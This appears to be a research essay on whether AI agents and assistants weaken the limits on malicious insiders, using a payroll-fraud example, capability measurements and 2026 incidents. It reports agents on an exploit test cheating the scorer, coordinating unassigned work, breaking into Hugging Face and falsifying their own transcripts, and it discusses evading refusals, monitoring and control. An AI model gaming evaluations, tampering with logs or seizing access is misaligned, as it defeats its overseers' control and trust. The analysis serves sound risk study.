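| Move the money without alerting a bank | Uncertain | Models know a lot about finance, but specialist work remains difficult |

If an AI agent's skills are uneven, much of the limit could remain. Suppose an agent had a 0.8 chance of success at three of the steps and 0.3 at the other two. It would complete the plan about 5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the clerk and 33% for a generalist with a 0.8 chance at every step. If the agent's chance at the two weak steps also rose to 0.8, it would match the generalist.

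### The knowledge that nobody writes down

A long-serving employee also knows how the organisation works in practice. A clerk may know that the finance manager checks carefully in April and hardly at all before the summer holiday, or which colleague never asks follow-up questions. Such knowledge helped Jérôme Kerviel, and probably some of the saboteurs who attacked after losing their access.

AI models seem to find unfamiliar organisations difficult, though the evidence is thin. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested them on ten tasks from companies' private software, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. Every company had its own rules and ways of writing code. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in only 38.8% of its attempts. The tasks may also have been hard for reasons unrelated to local rules, and a human expert new to the company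 might have struggled too.

Better instructions can close some of the gap. In the February experiment, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho asked a model to write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. He still thought starting again would be easier. He blamed part of the failure on the model's poor grasp of his preferences, but thought developers could probably find ways to give models that kind of information.

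An AI agent that has just taken over the clerk's job is like a skilled new recruit who knows the tax code and can program but doesn't know whom to avoid. It may learn quickly if the employer lets it read old emails, meeting notes and complaints, because staff reveal many of their habits in writing. It would have more trouble discovering that the finance manager always phones the warehouse before approving an unfamiliar name if neither the manager nor the warehouse staff have mentioned these calls in a message.

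## Do AI systems escape the limits of attention and working hours?

AI systems escape most of the limits that working hours and attention place on a person. An AI agent no more skilled than the payroll clerk could keep working after she went home and answer several colleagues at once. But AI systems remain unreliable on long tasks without human help, they can lose track of what they did earlier, and somebody has to supply the computers they run on.

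### What replaces each human limit

The clerk works about 2,000 hours a year. An agent can run for all 8,760, more than four times as many, if its employer leaves it on. The extra hours matter most for work that needs nobody else, such as searching files at night, and less when the agent has to wait for a manager's reply or the monthly payroll run.

Agents also tend to work faster than people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete successfully. They take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would keep revising it, and they need to look up less.

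A person can attend to only one thing at a time, but an organisation can run many instances of a model, which are copies that work separately. With 200 false entries, the clerk would have to deal with two queries at once about 19 times a year. An agent could leave the second query to another instance, but the instances would need a shared record of the cover stories, or they might tell two colleagues different things.

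An AI model doesn't get tired, but a long task can fill its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The software then has to drop or summarise earlier material, and a promise the model made on the first day may be lost. Developers measure the window in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A window of a million tokens holds about 2,500 pages of 300 words.

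A person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read a million-page archive. An AI agent would have to fill a million-token window 400 times. If each window took five minutes, one instance would finish in about 33 hours, and 400 instances working in parallel could finish in five minutes. But each window would hold only one four-hundredth of the archive, so an instance could easily miss a connection between a memo in one batch and an email in another.

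### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task, not how long the AI system takes.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because the agent succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

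Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks AI systems can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6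 months.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Human times are especially uncertain for the longest tasks because few people have done them under test conditions. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

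A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

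### Why a week-long horizon doesn't mean a week of reliable work

Assuming the working-week figure is METR's usual 50% horizon, an agent would fail at about half of week-long tasks. If a fraud needed four such tasks in a row and the agent had an independent 50% chance at each, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. Checking its work and trying again would improve its chances, as they would for the clerk, but only if nobody noticed the failures.

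METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and have results that software can check. METR therefore compares its agents to a new employee or freelance contractor rather than to someone who already knows the project. In earlier studies, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the overall quality of their work.

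The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

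Horizons appear much shorter in records of real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human intervention. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so improved ability may explain only part of the rise.

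In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such records with estimates based on METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on real research tasks. Naam derived the test-based horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But the gap is large and fits with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

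An agent can do some kinds of harm without a long horizon. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or instances could share the work. Searching an archive for passwords can be divided in the same way, since an agent that can reliably search one folder can search all of them, and a mistake in one need not spoil the rest. Payroll fraud is harder to divide up, because a change to one false record may have to match several others, and the concealment continues for as long as the fraud does.

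However, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented evidence in April that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

### How much work AI agents already do

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

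People still directed and reviewed this work, so the figures don't show that Claude could run Anthropic's software projects by itself, but they do suggest that reviewers had far more to check. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since a long program can do the same job as a short one. Newsroom America reports that a METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, far less than a 45-fold increase. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

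OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person works, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's working time. However, running time is a poor measure of how much gets done, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once.

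### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together for days on a project that nobody had assigned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

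On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, the agents given these tasks noticed traces of other agents in the store and began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. About 1,200 eventually joined, and they posted over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

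The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly assumed that the test's automated scorer would also read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained the flags, and they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. On 11 July this work grew into an attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The attack wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

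One agent acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the organiser. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone.

The break-in is strong evidence that instances can combine their attention on a single problem for several days without a person organising them. It is weaker evidence of how long they could continue, or of how an agent would behave while also doing an ordinary job. These agents had no colleagues to satisfy and no regular work. They also didn't create their own workforce, since OpenAI had launched them and was paying for the computers. Without a smaller team for comparison, we can't tell how much 700 agents achieved that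 70 could not have.

### What 700 instances amount to in working years

The number of human working years that a group of instances supplies is roughly

instances × hours each one runs × speed relative to a person × share of the work that is useful ÷ 2,000

Suppose 700 instances, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, each run for 24 hours. Together they run for 16,800 hours, or 8.4 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table adds three more assumptions, one at a time.

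| Assumption added | Working years in one day |
|---|---|
| Each instance works at human speed and wastes nothing | 8.4 |
| Each works three times as fast as a person | 25.2 |
| Half of the work duplicates what other instances do | 12.6 |
| Only 35% of the remaining work succeeds | 4.4 |

Three times human speed is one reading of METR's "several times faster". The 35% comes from OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours and may not apply to hacking. The share of duplicated work is a guess, although the organising agent at Hugging Face reported "too many duplicate efforts". Less favourable assumptions would lower the total further, but even a tenth of it would be more than five months of one person's work in a day.

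These working years are not equivalent to one person's career, because separate instances share only what they write down, while someone who works on a problem for four years remembers what failed in the first year. Extra instances also can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If a fraud depends on next month's payroll run, 700 instances will have to wait for it, as the clerk would.

### Computing capacity and cost

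Every instance needs computer chips, so the number of instances is limited. This limit applies to the organisation as a whole and is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, capacity would double about every five and a half months. The computing power of the chips grew only 2.6 times over the same year, so each unit of computing power supported more agent work than before.

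Agents' time is cheap for small jobs but can become expensive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. An agent that secretly ran hundreds of extra instances could therefore produce a bill that somebody would question, but a single search of an archive might not. Reading the million pages would take about 400 million tokens, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed $3 per million. That would add little to the bill of a researcher who normally spends $23,000 a day.

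An organisation can also ration computing capacity. In August, OpenAI required work with Astra to take place in more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips used to train models of Astra's class fell by 59%. But OpenAI's researchers gave more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the decrease. Restricting one model may therefore not reduce the total amount of AI work much.

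### Lost context and repeated errors

An instance that takes over a long task knows only what it can find in its instructions, the files and any notes that earlier instances left. The agents on the message board dealt with this by writing things down. For example, when a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder gave it a dossier of the research so far. A malicious agent could preserve a cover story in the same way, but unlike the clerk, who can keep her story in her head, it would leave written evidence.

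Running more instances also prevents fewer failures than independent attempts would, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of GPT-5 would not have helped on the tasks it always failed. If every attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have failed on fewer than 2% of tasks.

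The agents at Hugging Face wasted effort on a shared mistake. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that many of the agents were trying to defeat, and the flags they generated in the first few hours would have been enough. Hundreds of people might have made the same mistake, but a group whose members had different training and experience would have been more likely to include someone who tested whether the check existed.

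Repeated errors can help an employer catch a malicious agent. If 200 forged payslips all contain the same mistake, an auditor who notices it in one can search for the others. But a trick that gets past one check may work just as reliably everywhere else.

### Activity logs

An agent's record often includes the reasoning the model wrote before each step, but reading it takes time. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, and their data was missing a small share of the agents' activity.

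Agents may also tamper with the record. Agents at Hugging Face researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

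## Does AI also raise the limit for human insiders?

An AI assistant can give a human insider skills and working hours they lack, while the insider keeps their own access, authority and motives. The assistant need not be misaligned, since it only has to follow instructions. There is fairly good evidence that people have used skills supplied by AI to get and keep jobs, but much weaker evidence that employees have used AI to steal or sabotage in ways they couldn't have managed alone.

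### What the payroll clerk can borrow

Suppose the payroll clerk keeps her job and attempts her five-step scheme with an AI assistant. She still has a 0.9 chance of entering the invented employees convincingly. At each step where the assistant helps, it raises her chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Steps where the assistant helps | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Altering the database log | 2% |
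| The log, the identity papers and moving the money | 14% |
| All four of her weak steps | 37% |

With help at all four steps, her chance is slightly higher than the generalist's 33%, because she is still better at payroll work. She also knows how the organisation works in practice, and can tell the assistant things that an AI agent new to the post would have to discover.

The assistant can also save her time. If it wrote a program that cut the upkeep of each false entry from ten minutes a week to one, she could maintain 300 entries in her spare time instead of 30, without learning to program. However, 300 invented employees would be easy to notice at a firm of two thousand.

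Some of her limits remain. When a colleague stops at her desk to ask about an unfamiliar name, she still has to answer. She also has to judge the assistant's work without understanding databases any better than before. If it wrongly tells her that the log is clean, she may not find out until the auditor does.

### Codebreaking with borrowed skill

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, a harmless example of AI supplying expertise. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals from one blurry scan in a 1969 French Army journal. It took six hours, and he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217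 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which normally takes two specialists.

Church thought that AI mostly brought "persistence". Traditional methods work on ciphers like this one but can take weeks, and historians have more important things to do, so it had gone unsolved partly because nobody had put in the time. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. He expected some of the rest to stay unsolved for years, because AI has less relevant data to work with.

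Church spent several evenings going over the result and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it, but a malicious insider can't safely ask an expert to check a forged passport. Mistakes in a decoded letter are also easier to notice, because a wrong solution usually produces nonsense, whereas a badly altered log may look fine to everyone except a database administrator.

### Amodei's argument about motive and ability

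Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues more broadly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that AI could make malicious individuals more dangerous. He builds on the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let small groups cause mass harm without large facilities or rare materials.

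Amodei concludes from this that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that few people will have both as long as few have the ability. He suggests that the two may be negatively correlated, since someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. AI could break this correlation by guiding a "disturbed loner" through work that now takes years of training. Amodei adds that AI might also enable people who already have the expertise to do more damage.

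He writes about individuals in general, mainly in connection with biological weapons. To see how the argument might apply to insiders, suppose an industry has a million employees with access to sensitive systems, but only 20,000 have the skill for a particular act of sabotage. One in 1,000 of those without the skill would like to commit it. The table shows how many employees have both the motive and the ability, before and after AI gives everyone the skill.

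| Share of skilled staff with the motive | Before AI | After AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 982 | 491 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 times |
| 1 in 500 | 40 | 1,020 | 26 times |

Amodei's negative correlation corresponds to the top row. The number of dangerous employees once AI is available hardly depends on the correlation, because nearly all of them come from the unskilled majority. The correlation matters because it determines how much protection the shortage of skill provided before AI.

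The correlation is probably weaker among employees than in the general population. The payroll clerk has a salary and a reputation to lose, just as a virologist does, so skilled and unskilled staff should differ less than a virologist and a disturbed loner do. Skilled employees also develop grievances at work, and technical staff carried out most of the sabotage in the Secret Service and CERT studies. Bruce Ivins, one of Amodei's exceptions, was an insider whose job gave him expertise and access to anthrax.

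Screening helps, but it doesn't restore the lost protection. If vetting halved the share of malicious people in every group, every number in the "before" and "after" columns would halve, but the proportional increases would stay the same. Most known insiders also turned after they joined. Restricting access does more. If only one in a hundred of these employees could reach the sensitive systems, the number of dangerous employees would fall from roughly 1,000 to about ten.

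The table makes the strong assumption that AI supplies all the missing skill. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Doubling an unskilled person's small chance of success would still leave it small, though models have improved considerably since those measurements.

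### Would insiders want the help?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI to cause mass harm may not choose to. A biological attack might infect the attacker and could take months of work, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, some terrorists are patient, and a single attacker would be enough.

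Impatience is even less likely to stop insider fraud, because money gives people a reason to persist with something tedious. The accountant who invented an employee collected the fake employee's wages for six years.

But unlike Amodei's loner, insiders often don't need AI to do harm. Most insiders in the Secret Service and CERT studies needed only ordinary commands they already knew. AI should matter more where an employer has blocked the easy methods, or where someone wants to do a kind of damage their job hasn't taught them to do.

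### The North Korean workers who borrowed a profession

North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the government. The scheme began before language models came into use (Anthropic, 2025). Although these workers obtain their access by fraud, they are still insiders because their employers gave it to them.

In the past, the North Korean workers had years of specialised training at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a group who did not appear able to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. They still passed technical interviews and, according to public reporting, held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Claude helped them invent career histories, prepare for interviews, do the work and answer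 colleagues. Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a coworker meant by a cheerful message about a picnic.

About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. By task, 61% was work on the parts of websites and apps that users see, 26% was other programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on the systems behind a website.

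The workers' employers used technical interviews to test skill, and so relied on them, perhaps unintentionally, to keep out people who couldn't do the job. AI weakened this barrier. It gave these workers skills that helped them get access in the first place, a possibility that the example of the payroll clerk leaves out. Limits on skill can therefore affect how many malicious insiders an organisation has, as well as what each can do.

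Anthropic also thinks each worker could now probably hold several jobs at once, which would have been impossible without AI. If so, AI saved them time as well as supplying skills they lacked. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many workers did this.

Anthropic inferred the workers' lack of skill largely from what they asked Claude, but competent programmers ask basic questions too. It could also see only the people who used Claude, so its findings may not apply to the whole scheme. The main harm it describes is that wages went to North Korea's weapons programmes. The case is good evidence that AI can give people enough skill to get and keep a job, but it doesn't show whether they could use that skill to defeat an employer's safeguards from inside.

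### Employees accused of using AI in 2026

Three accusations in 2026 involve insiders who consulted AI. No court had established any of them as fact when the reports appeared.

In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms, which he allegedly had no authority to enter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. Staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say the engineer used a workplace productivity tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and they cite chatbot prompts about building a recording device. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports the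 FBI's claim that he used his wife's chatbot to work out how to plant the device.

If the allegations are true, this case comes closest of the three to an insider borrowing skill from AI. But he was already an engineer, so we can't tell how much help he needed. The device also didn't stay hidden for long. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it sophisticated and designed to evade detection, and said its own models had helped staff understand it and trace where it came from. AI may have helped the investigators as much as the suspect. The company had found no sign that he had improperly accessed its models' weights, source code or customer data.

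The other two accusations involve less technical help. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* describes a former FBI counterintelligence supervisor who allegedly memorised seed phrases (the words that give control of cryptocurrency wallets) and consulted ChatGPT about leaving the country. If he did memorise the phrases, he didn't need a chatbot for the theft itself, because access and a good memory were enough.

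In November, a hospitality company called Dorsia sued a former senior engineer. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports Dorsia's claim that he used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival. Dorsia alleges that Claude warned him he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him, and that he ignored the warning. An engineer needs little or no help from AI to copy files he can already open.

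In all three cases, access seems to have mattered more than anything AI supplied. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI case and think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. Three cases are far too few to settle the question, though, and they wouldn't include an insider who used AI skilfully enough to escape suspicion.

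### Evidence from outside attackers

There is much more evidence about outsiders. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a November blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that these tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC thought standard security practices could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

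These attackers' tools mainly saved them hours of work. The tools found forgotten keys and unprotected systems that a person could have found with enough patience. A malicious employee might also benefit, for example by using such tools to find a password left in an old shared file.

The NCSC also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier. An insider with a password can skip some of the noisiest work, such as looking for a way into the network. But if a payroll clerk's account began searching every server, it would stand out more than a stranger's scan of the company's website, because outsiders scan websites all the time.

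Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes individuals who used AI to run campaigns against several victims, work that a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. In one campaign, an attacker started with a single stolen developer token, a code that lets software act on a developer's behalf, and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Many developers have such a token for their job, so the attack suggests that an ordinary employee's access might be enough to reach much more if the employer's defences are equally weak. Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show typical misuse.

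The finding that attacks weren't novel may not last. On 1 December, a week after Martin's post, the NCSC published a more urgent one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two posts are compatible because Martin's describes what attackers were doing, often with cheap models that anyone can download, while the December one describes what the best models could do in a test. If attackers eventually get models that capable, their attacks may become more novel.

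NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. This fits Amodei's argument that AI gives ability to people who already have a motive.

### Refusals

AI assistants refuse some harmful requests, which may keep an insider from using AI to make up for skills they lack. Refusals work best when a request is plainly dangerous. Amodei says that Anthropic trains Claude not to help with biological weapons and runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers that would help with them. For some models, this program makes up close to 5% of running costs. He accepts that people can get around any model's training, and that some other developers have no such program.

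An insider's requests can look much more ordinary. The North Korean workers mostly asked for help with programming, as millions of honest users do. The payroll clerk could ask how a database records changes, how to write a polite email to a finance manager, and what makes a bank question a transfer. None of these questions reveals a fraud, and she could ask them weeks apart.

An insider may also find it easier than an outsider to convince an AI system that a harmful request is legitimate. In 2025, Anthropic caught a criminal who had used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. He had told Claude that he was testing the organisations' security under official support contracts. A malicious system administrator could truthfully say that their job involves testing security.

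Even when a model recognises a problem, it may only give a warning, as Claude allegedly did in the Dorsia case. If one model refuses to help, an insider can try another, including models that run on a home computer and lack effective safeguards. Refusals probably work best against harms that require the best models, because the developers of those models can still control who uses them and for what.

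### Records

Conversations with an AI assistant usually leave a record. A clerk who asks a chatbot about forgery may leave a dated account of her intentions, which learning from a library book would not create. Investigators seem to have found such records useful in all three 2026 cases, even though the OpenAI engineer allegedly used his wife's account.

But people usually need a reason to look. OpenAI's staff had one because they had found a recording device, whereas nobody read the logs of Robert Hanssen's searches at the FBI for years. Anthropic discovered many of the North Korean workers' accounts through public reporting and banned them, but by then the workers had used Claude in their jobs. Automatic detection worked better against another North Korean group, which was trying to spread malware. Anthropic's systems banned two of the group's four accounts before it had sent any prompts,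 and the group abandoned the other two.

Suppose the assistant helps the payroll clerk with all four of her weak steps, which raises her chance of completing the plan to 37%, but its records have a 90% chance of exposing her before she finishes. Her overall chance then falls to 3.7%, which is still five times her chance without help. The records would need about a 98% chance of exposing her to cancel the advantage. A much lower chance of exposure could still deter her if she fears prison more than she wants the money.

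An employer can review AI conversations on a company account but generally can't see those on a personal one. If the clerk runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no AI company has a copy of the conversations either. But she then has to get the payroll data out of the office, and the employer's systems may record that she copied it.

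## What still limits an AI insider, and what can replace the lost limits?

An insider needs more than skill and time. An AI agent in the payroll clerk's job might be able to forge documents, alter a database and work all night, but it still couldn't pay anyone until the finance manager released the money, unless it found a way around that rule. Martin and Mercer attribute insiders' advantage over outsiders to the organisation's trust in them, their access, their knowledge of its security and sometimes their authority over other people. Employers grant most of these and can withhold them from an AI agent.

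### The case that ability isn't power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Many people who worry about extremely capable AI doubt that anyone could keep it from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power.

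They expect organisations to extend trust in stages. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the company would shut it down long before giving it more important work. Important decisions also have to pass through existing controls, such as financial approvals and safety regulations.

An AI system could try to talk people out of applying those controls, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that people in tests of AI persuasion usually have little to lose by agreeing. In one test, people were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many might do anyway. A finance manager who approved false payments, by contrast, could lose their job.

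The September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable payroll agent would still need the manager's approval.

The argument is strongest for physical harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous material, whoever places them. An agent that can only send emails would need someone else to do the laboratory work.

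AI agents also need computers to run on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the open internet, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they did not copy their parameters, the numbers that make up the model, off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore still switch the agents off.

### How ability can turn into access

Employers often rely on software to enforce these limits, and finding software flaws is one of the things AI models do best. In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit serious flaws. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should worry about losing control of such a model as well as about people misusing it.

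The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest evidence that agents can gain access nobody gave them. Pistillo and colleagues also cite contrived tests in which models secretly tried to use tools that were off limits.

If the payroll software decides who can release payments, an agent that finds a flaw in it might give itself the finance manager's permission. The agent would have a harder time if the manager had to confirm the monthly total with the bank by phone, because it would also have to deceive a person.

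There is less evidence that AI can gain access through persuasion. In the AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but the attempt doesn't show that this method works. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, which an agent may not need to do. A manager who gives an agent wider permissions so that it can finish the bookkeeping sooner probably thinks this is sensible.

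Organisations may also come to trust AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US government's use of AI in sensitive work grew sharply in the six months before their June 2026 memo, and that AI reportedly now helps to identify military targets in live operations. This is only partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because their 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI.

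Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds on some of this. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research and investment.

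They still expect extra money to do more good if developers spend it on control rather than on aligning models' goals. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents in recent incidents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on human insiders, because an agent that covered its tracks well might not have been noticed.

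Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is much more pessimistic. Speaking in a personal capacity in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. Unless development slows, he sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He is forecasting what much stronger systems could do, so today's incidents can't show whether he is right.

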